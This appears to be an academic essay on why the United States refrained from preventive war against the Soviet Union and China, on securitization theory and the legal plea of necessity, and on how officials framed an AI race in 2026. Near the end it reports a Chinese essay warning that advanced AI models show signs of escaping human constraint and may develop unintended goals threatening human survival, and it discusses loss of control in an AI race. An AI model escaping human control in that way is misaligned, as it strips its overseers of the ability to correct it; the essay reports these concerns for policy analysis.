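The argument became public that summer, while American troops were fighting in Korea. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, called for preventive war in a speech at the Boston naval shipyard. According to *What Are We Waiting For?*, a study of the controversy, Matthews reminded his audience that the patriots of the American Revolution had started a war with Britain and become "aggressors for freedom". In the speech's title, he invited Americans to become "aggressors for peace". The administration disowned the speech almost at once.

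A week later Truman spoke to the nation about Korea. In the text published by the Truman Library (1950), he rejected preventive war as "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". At about the same time the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. TIME later reported that he now headed a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics. Matthews kept his post until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

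Anderson's removal shows that an officer could not safely advocate preventive war in public. It is weaker evidence of what the government thought in private, because the administration had practical reasons to silence such talk. It needed its allies' help in Korea, and if a Soviet leader had believed Matthews, he might have decided to strike first. Truman was less consistent in private. In a diary note of January 1952, he imagined giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum and destroying Soviet and Chinese cities if it refused. He never turned the idea into policy, and the note reads more like anger than planning.

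Both men who got into trouble also appealed to America's moral character. Matthews took his precedent from the country's founding, and Anderson said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The belief that America is a righteous nation can therefore support an attack as well as forbid one. Silverstone's norm depends on the more specific belief that righteous nations do not strike first.

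### Eisenhower's private doubts and public answer

By 1953 the United States was no longer short of nuclear bombs. It had more than a thousand, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few aircraft able to deliver them to American cities. If moral objections ever kept an American president from ordering a tempting attack on the Soviet Union, they most likely did so in these years.

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 September President Eisenhower sent a memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the expense of staying ahead in the arms race indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In those circumstances, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the most favourable moment.

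When a reporter raised the subject at a press conference eleven months later, Eisenhower called a preventive war "an impossibility today" (*The President's News Conference*, 1954). He argued that a nuclear war would itself leave cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead, which was the kind of catastrophe that a quick preventive war was supposed to avoid. Another reporter asked whether his objections were only military. Eisenhower replied that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but that the idea was too unthinkable to need them. The national security policy he approved in January 1955 formally rejected preventive war.

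Eisenhower put the moral reason last in public, although a president usually gains by putting it first. This suggests that the expected destruction weighed most with him. His private memorandum supports this reading, because he had not treated American values as already ruling out preventive war, and the one moral idea he used, duty, counted in favour of attack. Yet he raised the possibility when the military balance was about as favourable as it would ever be, and dropped it. Fear for Western Europe and conscience could each explain this, and the record does not settle how much each contributed.

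### "Pearl Harbor in reverse"

The clearest appeal to national character comes from a different decision, over the Soviet missiles that American spy planes found in Cuba in October 1962. Most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing them without warning. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, compared such a strike to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and said one might expect it of the Soviet Union but not of the United States. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the president's brother, took up the argument, saying that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions and would kill thousands of Cubans.

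The argument seems to have persuaded at least one supporter of an air strike, the Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon. He later recalled that Robert Kennedy's appeal to American tradition had turned him against a strike, and that he had not thought of it that way before. His testimony is stronger evidence than a dove's because he had favoured attacking, although he gave it about 25 years later. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was silly because the United States had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons in Cuba.

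The air strike also had practical risks. The president's generals told him that even a successful raid would probably leave some of the known missiles intact, and these might be fired at American cities. Moscow could also have retaliated against West Berlin. Robert Kennedy's moral scruples had limits. On the first day of the crisis, he had wondered aloud whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invading. He and Ball objected to attacking by surprise. A warning would have met that objection, but it would have given the missile crews time to prepare. The naval quarantine let the president avoid both a surprise attack and an immediate battle, so we cannot tell from that choice which he feared more.

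### Options against China

If the people who made the Pearl Harbor argument firmly believed it, they should have made it again when they turned to China a few months later. In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that he was negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow mainly to stop or delay the Chinese bomb. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

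Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace what followed. In February Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might induce or force China to join a test ban. In April the Chiefs listed options ranging from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, a naval blockade and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, who rarely urged caution, advised that open military force was "unrealistic". He warned that China might break an agreement signed under duress or retaliate, that the fighting could spread, and that Washington would struggle to justify the attack to other countries.

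Kennedy was drawn to methods the United States could deny using. William Foster, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled him musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. At a White House meeting in June 1963, Foster himself said that Washington and Moscow together could deal with China, if necessary by "an accidental drop on their facilities". The government deleted that phrase when it first published the record, according to Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

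In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the plant at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier and did not want another plan based on hope. The CIA and the Taiwanese nevertheless agreed to study the idea together. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air attacks, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

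In Burr and Richelson's account of these discussions, nobody objects that an attack would be un-American. The officials asked whether it would work, who would retaliate and whether anyone would find out. Their interest in secrecy could mean that they were ashamed of the idea, but it could equally mean that they wanted to avoid a war and a diplomatic scandal. Planning an attack is also very different from ordering one, which Kennedy never did. Even so, if a norm had made preventive attack unthinkable, there should be more evidence of it in a year of deliberations.

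### The approach to Moscow

Soviet cooperation would have reduced most of the risks of striking China's programme. Relations between Moscow and Beijing were deteriorating, and Moscow had already stopped helping the Chinese programme. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested to Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. A Pentagon paper described steps that began with political persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

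Bundy raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in May 1963. Dobrynin would not discuss it and complained instead about an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force as part of a bargain. In July he sent Harriman to Moscow to finish the test ban treaty and told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He played down the danger and said that countries became more restrained once they had nuclear weapons, while those without them shouted the loudest.

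Khrushchev had his own reasons for refusing. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties had just broken down, and news that he was plotting with Washington against a fellow communist state would have damaged him throughout the communist world. Kennedy, however, was prepared to tolerate, and perhaps to join, an unprovoked attack on China so long as the Soviet Union did not object. That condition suggests that the United States held back because it feared a wider war, since a belief that such attacks are wrong would not have depended on Soviet consent.

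### Robert Johnson's studies

While the White House looked for partners, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. He thought Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He expected the bomb to bring China prestige and influence over its neighbours, but thought Washington could offset this by reassuring its allies.

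Robert Komer, one of Bundy's staff, saw at once that Johnson's low estimate of the harm from a nuclear China weakened the case for attack. Suppose officials put that harm at 20 units a year and think a strike has an even chance of delaying the bomb by five years. The strike is then worth 50 units, and they might accept losses of 30 from angry allies and Chinese retaliation. If Johnson persuades them that the harm is only 4 units a year, the strike is worth 10 and no longer makes sense, even though their view of the morality of preventive war has not changed.

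In April 1964 Johnson completed a top secret study of direct action itself. He compared four methods:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Too many flights needed to destroy the targets completely |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and American help would be obvious |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | No suitable agents were available |
| A hundred-man team dropped from Taiwan | Could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

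Johnson thought an attack would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might have missed some of the plants, and he thought a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Critics would call the attack racist, since the United States had let other countries build the bomb. He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability did not justify action "which would involve great political costs or high military risks".

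Johnson's doubts about intelligence were better founded than he knew. American analysts expected China to use plutonium and wrongly believed that Baotou had a reactor to make it. Johnson thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and might never be completed. The plant had in fact been producing weapons-grade uranium since January, and that uranium went into the first Chinese bomb. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

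Not everyone accepted Johnson's calm view. Bundy thought the State Department was understating the political effects of a Chinese bomb, and had written that he was "for it" when Komer raised further work on preventive action. As late as October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. That paper was an outlier, but the policy rested on a contested estimate, which a more frightened president might have rejected.

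### The decision of September 1964

By late summer, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China. On 15 September the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, met Bundy, the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, and the CIA's director, John McCone. They agreed that letting China test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and President Johnson approved their advice the same day. They also agreed that if the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, it would look closely at attacking the nuclear plants. The advisers wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning, or even cooperation in preventive military action. When Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin ten days later, the ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

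The advisers probably did not mean "unprovoked" as a moral or legal standard, because they were willing to explore a joint attack with the Soviet Union that would have been just as unprovoked. President Johnson also had a personal reason for caution, since he was seven weeks from an election and was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, who had a reputation for recklessness. Burr and Richelson think his wish to avoid a war with China mattered more, and they note that he later limited the bombing of North Vietnam for the same reason.

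After the test, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, reconsidered using force as part of a wider policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, but recommended treaties instead. The fears of 1963 proved exaggerated, since China did not use its weapons to launch a campaign of conquest. That vindicates Johnson's analysis, but it does not show what the president would have done if he had believed the more alarming analysis.

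### Which explanation fits which date

The practical reasons for restraint were stronger at some times than at others. The table gives an assessment of each, with the moral explanation in the last row.

| Explanation | Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Soviet Union, 1950–54 | China, 1961–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs | Strong | Fades as the stockpile grows from about 300 to 1,700 | Irrelevant, though a non-nuclear attack needed many aircraft |
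| Soviet power in Europe | Strong | Strong | Weak unless Moscow came to China's aid |
| Doubtful intelligence | Strong | Strong: the U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union in 1956 | Strong |
| Fear of escalation | Moderate: a long war, but no Soviet bomb | Rising with the Soviet arsenal | Moderate: China could hit Taiwan and American bases |
| The rival's bomb would change little | Weak | Weak | Strong from October 1963 |
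| Moral self-image | Plausible, but thinly documented | Stated in secret and in public | Barely visible |

In every period, at least two practical explanations are strong, so the moral explanation is never needed to account for why the United States did not strike. The moral explanation is strongest for 1950 to 1954, when the shortage of bombs was ending and officials wrote down moral objections that they were not obliged to make. It is weakest for China, which was a far weaker target and where US planning for a strike went further. Because the practical obstacles were lower there, a strong norm should have been most visible in that case.

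Silverstone could reply that the norm limited the methods officials would consider. Kennedy looked for an anonymous aeroplane, a Taiwanese commando team or a Soviet partner, and Johnson's advisers chose to wait for China to start a fight. Each of these would have spared the president from ordering an open, unprovoked American attack. The norm may have ruled out such an attack, the most straightforward method, and left officials with methods that did not work. That would count as an effect of the norm. But an open attack also carried the greatest risk of war, so that risk could also explain the choice of methods.

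In a roughly comparable case, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear installations during border fighting in August 1969 but did not attack, although historians are unsure whether it meant to. Truman had called preventive war the weapon of dictators, but if a dictatorship facing a similar choice also held back, democratic values are not the only cause of restraint.

### How often law appears

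Law is almost absent from these records as a reason for restraint. The conclusions of NSC-68, a National Security Council paper, make it an American aim to bring Soviet conduct into line with the principles of the UN Charter, and Nitze's team wanted any settlement with Moscow to respect those principles. But the passage that rejects war does not mention the Charter. Truman affirmed the American pledge to the Charter in the same broadcast in which he rejected preventive war, but as a separate point about Korea. Eisenhower praised the Charter's ideals at the start of his press conference but did not mention it in either of his answers on preventive war.

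Legal objections are even harder to find in the record on China. In Burr and Richelson's history of four years of planning, no official gives the Charter or international law as a reason not to strike. Some of the most relevant papers, including the records of the planning group with Taiwan, remain unavailable and might contain legal advice. But the options suggest that lawyers had little part in designing them. If Moscow had agreed to joint action, France would have been the only permanent member of the Security Council likely to object, since Taiwan then held China's seat. The two superpowers could at least have tried to get the Council's authorization, but none of the proposals Burr and Richelson describe included asking for it.

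No one used the most obvious legal excuse either, which was to present a Taiwanese raid as part of an unfinished civil war. Washington recognized the government in Taiwan as the government of all China, and the ban on force between states does not cover civil wars. Officials who felt bound by a rule would have had reason to look for such an argument. Cuba was the exception, because State Department lawyers told Kennedy that the form of action there would affect its legality.

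Law came closest to mattering in Robert Johnson's study of April 1964. He thought other countries might accept an attack if China had openly flouted worldwide arms control treaties or had attacked one of its neighbours. The second condition resembles the self-defence exception. Johnson was considering what foreign opinion would tolerate rather than what the Charter permitted, but the two overlap. A lawful attack would have brought fewer protests, so even a selfish government had some reason to prefer one. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a memorandum of September 1964 in which Johnson again warned of lasting political damage. The prospect of such damage was a small deterrent of the kind Guzman's theory predicts, alongside several larger ones.

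Koh's theory suggests that the law's influence may be hidden, because an official who has fully absorbed a rule may experience it as a moral conviction and never cite the text. American prosecutors had just helped to convict German leaders at Nuremberg of waging aggressive war, so people like Ball could hardly have kept law and morality entirely apart. But they explained their objections by citing Pearl Harbor and American tradition, not the treaties the United States had signed in 1928 and 1945. Neither the Soviet nor the Chinese case provides any of the three kinds of evidence that would show an effect of law. The attacks did not look both feasible and worthwhile, the legal rule is missing from the private record, and other explanations are sufficient.

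### A norm that weakened

If moral self-image did restrain American leaders, the restraint did not last in that form. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* notes that large majorities in Congress authorized the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that surveys found steady public support for it. Silverstone considers it the first preventive war in American history and argues that the norm against preventive war had lost its power by then. Hillary Clinton later promised to use force as president if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon, and Silverstone observed in Military Strategy Magazine that other politicians and commentators barely discussed the idea. Strikes on Iran followed in 2025 and 2026.

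A sceptic could say that the norm against such attacks was never strong. The Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe in reply to an attack, while Iraq and Iran had no comparable way to retaliate, so the same calculation would produce restraint in 1950 and war in 2003. China in 1964 fits this account less well, because it could not strike the American mainland either. But President Johnson's advisers had come to think a Chinese bomb was tolerable, while President George W. Bush's advisers did not think the same of an Iraqi bomb.

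Nitze's team had foreseen that moral objections might give way. In its section on isolation, NSC-68 considers what would happen if the Soviet Union dominated Europe and Asia and the United States stood alone. It says many Americans might then come to favour a surprise attack "in a desperate attempt to alter decisively the balance of power". NSC-68 objects that such an attack would probably come too late to leave a tolerable world, but does not suggest that Americans would still find it repugnant.

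## Securitization: how calling a threat existential suspends ordinary rules

Nitze's team expected that frightened Americans might come to favour an attack they had once found repugnant. Leaders can deliberately create that change by persuading others that the country may not survive. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and claims the right to take emergency measures, and an audience accepts or refuses the claim.

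### Speaker, threat and audience

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the book's distinction between three ways a society can treat an issue. Many issues never reach the government. Others become political, and officials debate them and spend money on them under the normal rules. An issue is securitized when somebody frames it as an urgent threat to survival and so takes it outside those rules. Suppose two countries share a river. The river may at first concern only fishermen and later become a subject of budget debates. If a minister then calls an upstream dam a threat to the nation's existence, the dam may become a reason to send troops.

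In his essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared the word "security" to a promise or a bet. Saying "I promise" makes the promise, and an official who declares something a matter of security likewise claims special powers over it by saying so. The theory therefore doesn't address whether the threat is real. It can help explain how governments win support for a war, but it can't help a minister decide whether the alarm is justified.

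President George W. Bush made a claim of this kind in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002. He said the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, proof that "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Within four days, both houses of Congress had authorized war.

Calling a threat existential is powerful because it lowers the amount of evidence a government needs to justify a strike. If a government would lose 30 units by striking and 100 if a rival used its new weapon, it has reason to strike only when it thinks the chance of the rival using the weapon is above 30 per cent. If ministers accept that the state itself is at stake and raise the possible loss to 10,000, any chance above 0.3 per cent is enough. Hardly any intelligence report could then reassure them, even though they have learned nothing new about the rival.

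### What helps the claim succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe three conditions that make an audience more likely to accept that a threat is existential. The speaker has to present a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs authority with the audience, and the threat should have features that people already associate with danger, such as tanks on a border. Bush's speech met all three conditions. As president, he had access to secret intelligence, and he was speaking a year after the attacks of 11 September about a ruler who had used chemical weapons and invaded two neighbours.

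In securitization theory, calling something an existential threat is only a "securitizing move." The move succeeds when the audience accepts the claim widely enough to make emergency measures possible, even if the government never takes them. The same claim can succeed with one audience and fail with another. Congress accepted the case against Iraq, but the United States and Britain abandoned a draft Security Council resolution because they could not get enough votes.

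In a 2008 study of Britain's decision to join the Iraq war, the political scientist Paul Roe separated an audience's acceptance that a threat exists from its acceptance of the proposed response. Many people in Britain thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous but didn't think that justified an invasion. Parliament's vote for the war, by 412 to 149, mattered more than public opinion because it gave Tony Blair's government the formal support it needed.

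Stritzel (2007) finds the theory vague and inconsistent. If calling something a security issue makes it one, the speaker's authority should not matter, yet the theory makes success depend on it. The three conditions are also easy to find once a speech has succeeded. A better test would be to rate the conditions beforehand and then see which speeches persuaded people.

### Secret decisions and slow routine

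The audience is the least developed part of the theory. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes that the original version assumes a receptive audience that simply gives or refuses consent. In decisions about force, the public may not hear the claim until the operation is over, as with the Maduro raid. Voters had no chance to accept or refuse the attacks on China's nuclear plants that Kennedy's officials discussed in 1963.

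One reply is that secret decisions have audiences too. Mark Salter, a Canadian scholar, distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own standards of persuasion. In 1963 the audience was a few advisers, and Robert Johnson's studies gave them grounds to doubt that a Chinese bomb was intolerable. This reply lets the theory cover secret decisions but makes it less distinctive, since "securitization" then means little more than winning an argument in a small meeting. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also observed that once a society accepts a whole field, such as defence, as a matter of security, officials no longer have to argue for each secret measure, so secrecy results partly from claims that earlier audiences accepted.

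Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, and others in the Paris School put more weight on routine than on speeches. They study how police forces, border guards and intelligence agencies define threats through databases, patrols and budgets. On this view, a dramatic speech may only describe what these agencies already do.

American counter-terrorism law partly supports both sides. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made an emergency decision to authorize force against those responsible, with a single vote against. Later administrations used the same law against groups that had not existed in 2001, including al-Shabaab in Somalia, usually without asking Congress again. The speeches of 2001 made the first operations possible, but lawyers and planners extended them over the next two decades with little public argument.

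Safety standards can also change in this way. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organizations use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to set aside the tests that military systems normally have to pass. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought experts should measure such risks while elected governments decided which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West show that a claim about survival can weaken a rule without anyone declaring an emergency. But they group talk of an arms race, which is an argument for speed, with warnings of extinction, even though several people who give those warnings have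 asked companies to slow down.

### Whether governments suspend the law or reread it

The theory describes securitization as breaking free of rules, and a few officials have talked about law that way. Dean Acheson, who had favoured an air strike during the Cuban missile crisis, told American international lawyers in 1963 that "the survival of states is not a matter of law". The State Department's lawyers, by contrast, had stretched the law to cover the quarantine the president wanted.

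Some treaties let governments legally suspend certain rules, on conditions. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government set aside some rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but the government must notify the Council of Europe and do no more than the situation strictly requires. After September 2001, Britain used this clause to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004, eight of nine judges in the House of Lords ruled against the scheme. Most of them drew the same distinction as Roe, between accepting a threat and accepting the response. They accepted that there was an emergency but found that it did not justify detaining foreigners while leaving equally dangerous British citizens free. Only Lord Hoffmann flatly denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. Parliament replaced the scheme the following March.

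The UN Charter has no such clause for the ban on force, so a government that believes its survival is at stake usually claims self-defence and interprets a word such as "imminent" more broadly. Whether the attacker suspended the law or reinterpreted it makes little difference to the state under attack, but it matters more for later cases. A suspension has a start date and should have an end, while a new reading of "imminent" remains available for other governments to adopt or reject.

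### The International Court and the survival of a state

The International Court of Justice faced the question of survival most directly in 1996, after the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that using them would generally violate the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But they could not decide whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

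The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, which passed only on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. Some judges voted against it because they believed that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. The judges neither accepted nor rejected the claim of survival, and because of it they could not answer a question they were responsible for answering.

The opinion gives a government planning a preventive strike less support than its most quoted phrase suggests. The judges left open which weapons a state may use once it is lawfully defending itself, not when it may start a war. They agreed unanimously that a threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. The opinion is also only advisory.

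A standard based on survival can also expand. For years, Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression only if the aggression threatened the existence of the state. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. A state can lose a province and survive, so the new wording covers many more situations.

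### The plea of necessity

The law of state responsibility, which sets out what follows when a state breaks an international obligation, has its own defence for emergencies. Unlike Franck's plea in mitigation, which leaves the act unlawful, a successful plea of necessity means that the act was not wrongful while the emergency lasted, although the state may still owe compensation. The International Law Commission set out its conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility, which it completed in 2001:

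- The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

The commission's best example of an act that might qualify is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The Liberian tanker had run aground in international waters off Cornwall and begun to spill its oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The crew had already left, and no state protested.

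Hungary invoked necessity to justify abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the International Court accepted that the defence exists in customary law but rejected Hungary's plea, because the environmental dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. It also said that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A supporter of preventive force could quote that remark, but would have to show that a rival's future attack was certain, which is much harder than showing that it was possible.

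Article 26 also rules out the necessity defence for most attacks, because necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Belgium nevertheless raised necessity before the Court in 1999 to defend the bombing of Yugoslavia, arguing that NATO was protecting values that were themselves peremptory. The case ended before the Court ruled on that argument. A smaller use of force might fall outside Article 26 if it did not amount to aggression, but bombing another state's laboratories would still harm that state's essential interests.

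### What officials have said about AI

Official language about AI has followed parts of this pattern. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation and defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in wartime secrecy, so the comparison implied an enemy and a deadline.

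The commission asked for more ordinary measures than its comparison to the Manhattan Project suggested. It wanted Congress to provide long-term contracts for AI companies and a rating that would put those companies' orders ahead of other customers' under existing defence law. It did not ask anyone to break a rule. A year later President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he ordered a programme to apply AI to scientific research, but he did not set up the race to AGI that the commission wanted. The commission had limited authority, and the threat it described was hard to see. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

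Trump spoke more often about winning than about survival. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). That remark has a point of no return and implies a way out, staying ahead, but it lacks a clear threat. Trump also weakened any sense of emergency by repeating that the United States was far in front. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to a securitizing move when he said that losing the lead to China "would be a national security threat".

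Leaders who securitize an issue normally ask their audience for extra powers, but Trump was resisting new rules. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He gave a race with a rival as his reason not to restrict companies at home. He did not claim a right to use force in these remarks.

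The September debate also included a failed attempt at securitization. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. All three knew the technology well, and some of those calling for a slower pace warned that AI could endanger humanity. But Trump, the audience that mattered most, refused. He compared the fears to "hoaxes" and said the country was not going to put on the brakes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Congress was more receptive. Johnson accepted the need for some safety measures, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action to slow development.

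In mid-November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Two months earlier, China had dismissed similar American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

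The proposals that follow this warning are cautious. Qing Yuan wants governments to keep AI under human control and set firm limits, but also to leave industry room to experiment, and wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan also accuses unnamed countries of treating too much of AI as a security matter, citing their export controls. The essay thus describes a threat to survival while objecting to securitization by rivals. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers took the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown.

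### A rival or the technology as the threat

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended their theory to claims that reach beyond one state, which they called macrosecuritization. During the Cold War, the West said it was defending the free world, and the Soviet bloc said it was defending socialism. Physical dangers such as nuclear war or climate change can support the wider claim that all of humanity is at risk. The commission named a rival as the danger, while Qing Yuan warned that the technology threatens survival.

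| | A rival as the threat | The technology as the threat |
|---|---|---|
| What has to survive | The state and its way of life | Humanity |
| Who has to accept the claim | Legislators, voters and allies | Rival governments as well |
| Measures it supports | Racing, secrecy, export controls and, at the extreme, attack | Shared limits, inspection and a joint slowdown |
| Main difficulty | The rival responds in the same way | Each side suspects the other of cheating |

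The wider claim, that a threat endangers everyone, is less likely to succeed because its audience includes the enemy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, with no state able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said that atomic war threatened everyone, but neither trusted the other enough to act first. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 doctoral thesis that rivalry between great powers is the main reason such claims fail.

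Attempts to frame a threat as existential can also succeed in part. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the arms race, so the shared fear was one motive among several.

The United States and China have taken small steps of this kind on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That day, Trump told reporters he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to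 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both leaders could make these ordinary diplomatic agreements without believing that humanity is in danger.

A government may also believe both claims at once. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes states to defeat by a rival, war and the loss of human control over AI, and that trying to avoid defeat makes the loss of control more likely. In a declaration attached to the 1996 opinion, Bedjaoui wrote that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above humanity's. Applying this view to AI would mean accepting some risk of falling behind to reduce the risk to everyone.

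A government that blames the technology itself could still use force. If superintelligence would endanger the whole world, the government could present an attack on a foreign laboratory as a rescue, and some strategists have already discussed attacks on AI programmes. The plea of necessity would probably fail for the same reasons as it would for other attacks. The state under attack could not reliably tell whether the attacker wanted to prevent a catastrophe or keep the technology for itself, and Article 51 would entitle it to fight back in either case.

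## Why fear of a rival's superintelligence creates pressure to strike

A government can have a strong reason to attack even when nobody has exaggerated the threat. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that when one of two states is about to become much stronger, they may go to war even if each knows the other's strength and aims. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to destroy them, and find that such a promise is very hard to make believable.

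### How an expected shift in power can cause a war

A government has a motive for preventive force when it expects a rival that is now its equal to pull far ahead. The rival may promise to go on sharing territory, trade and influence as before, and may mean it. But once the rival is stronger, nothing will force it to keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The government then compares a war now, which it might win, with a future in which it has to accept whatever the rival offers.

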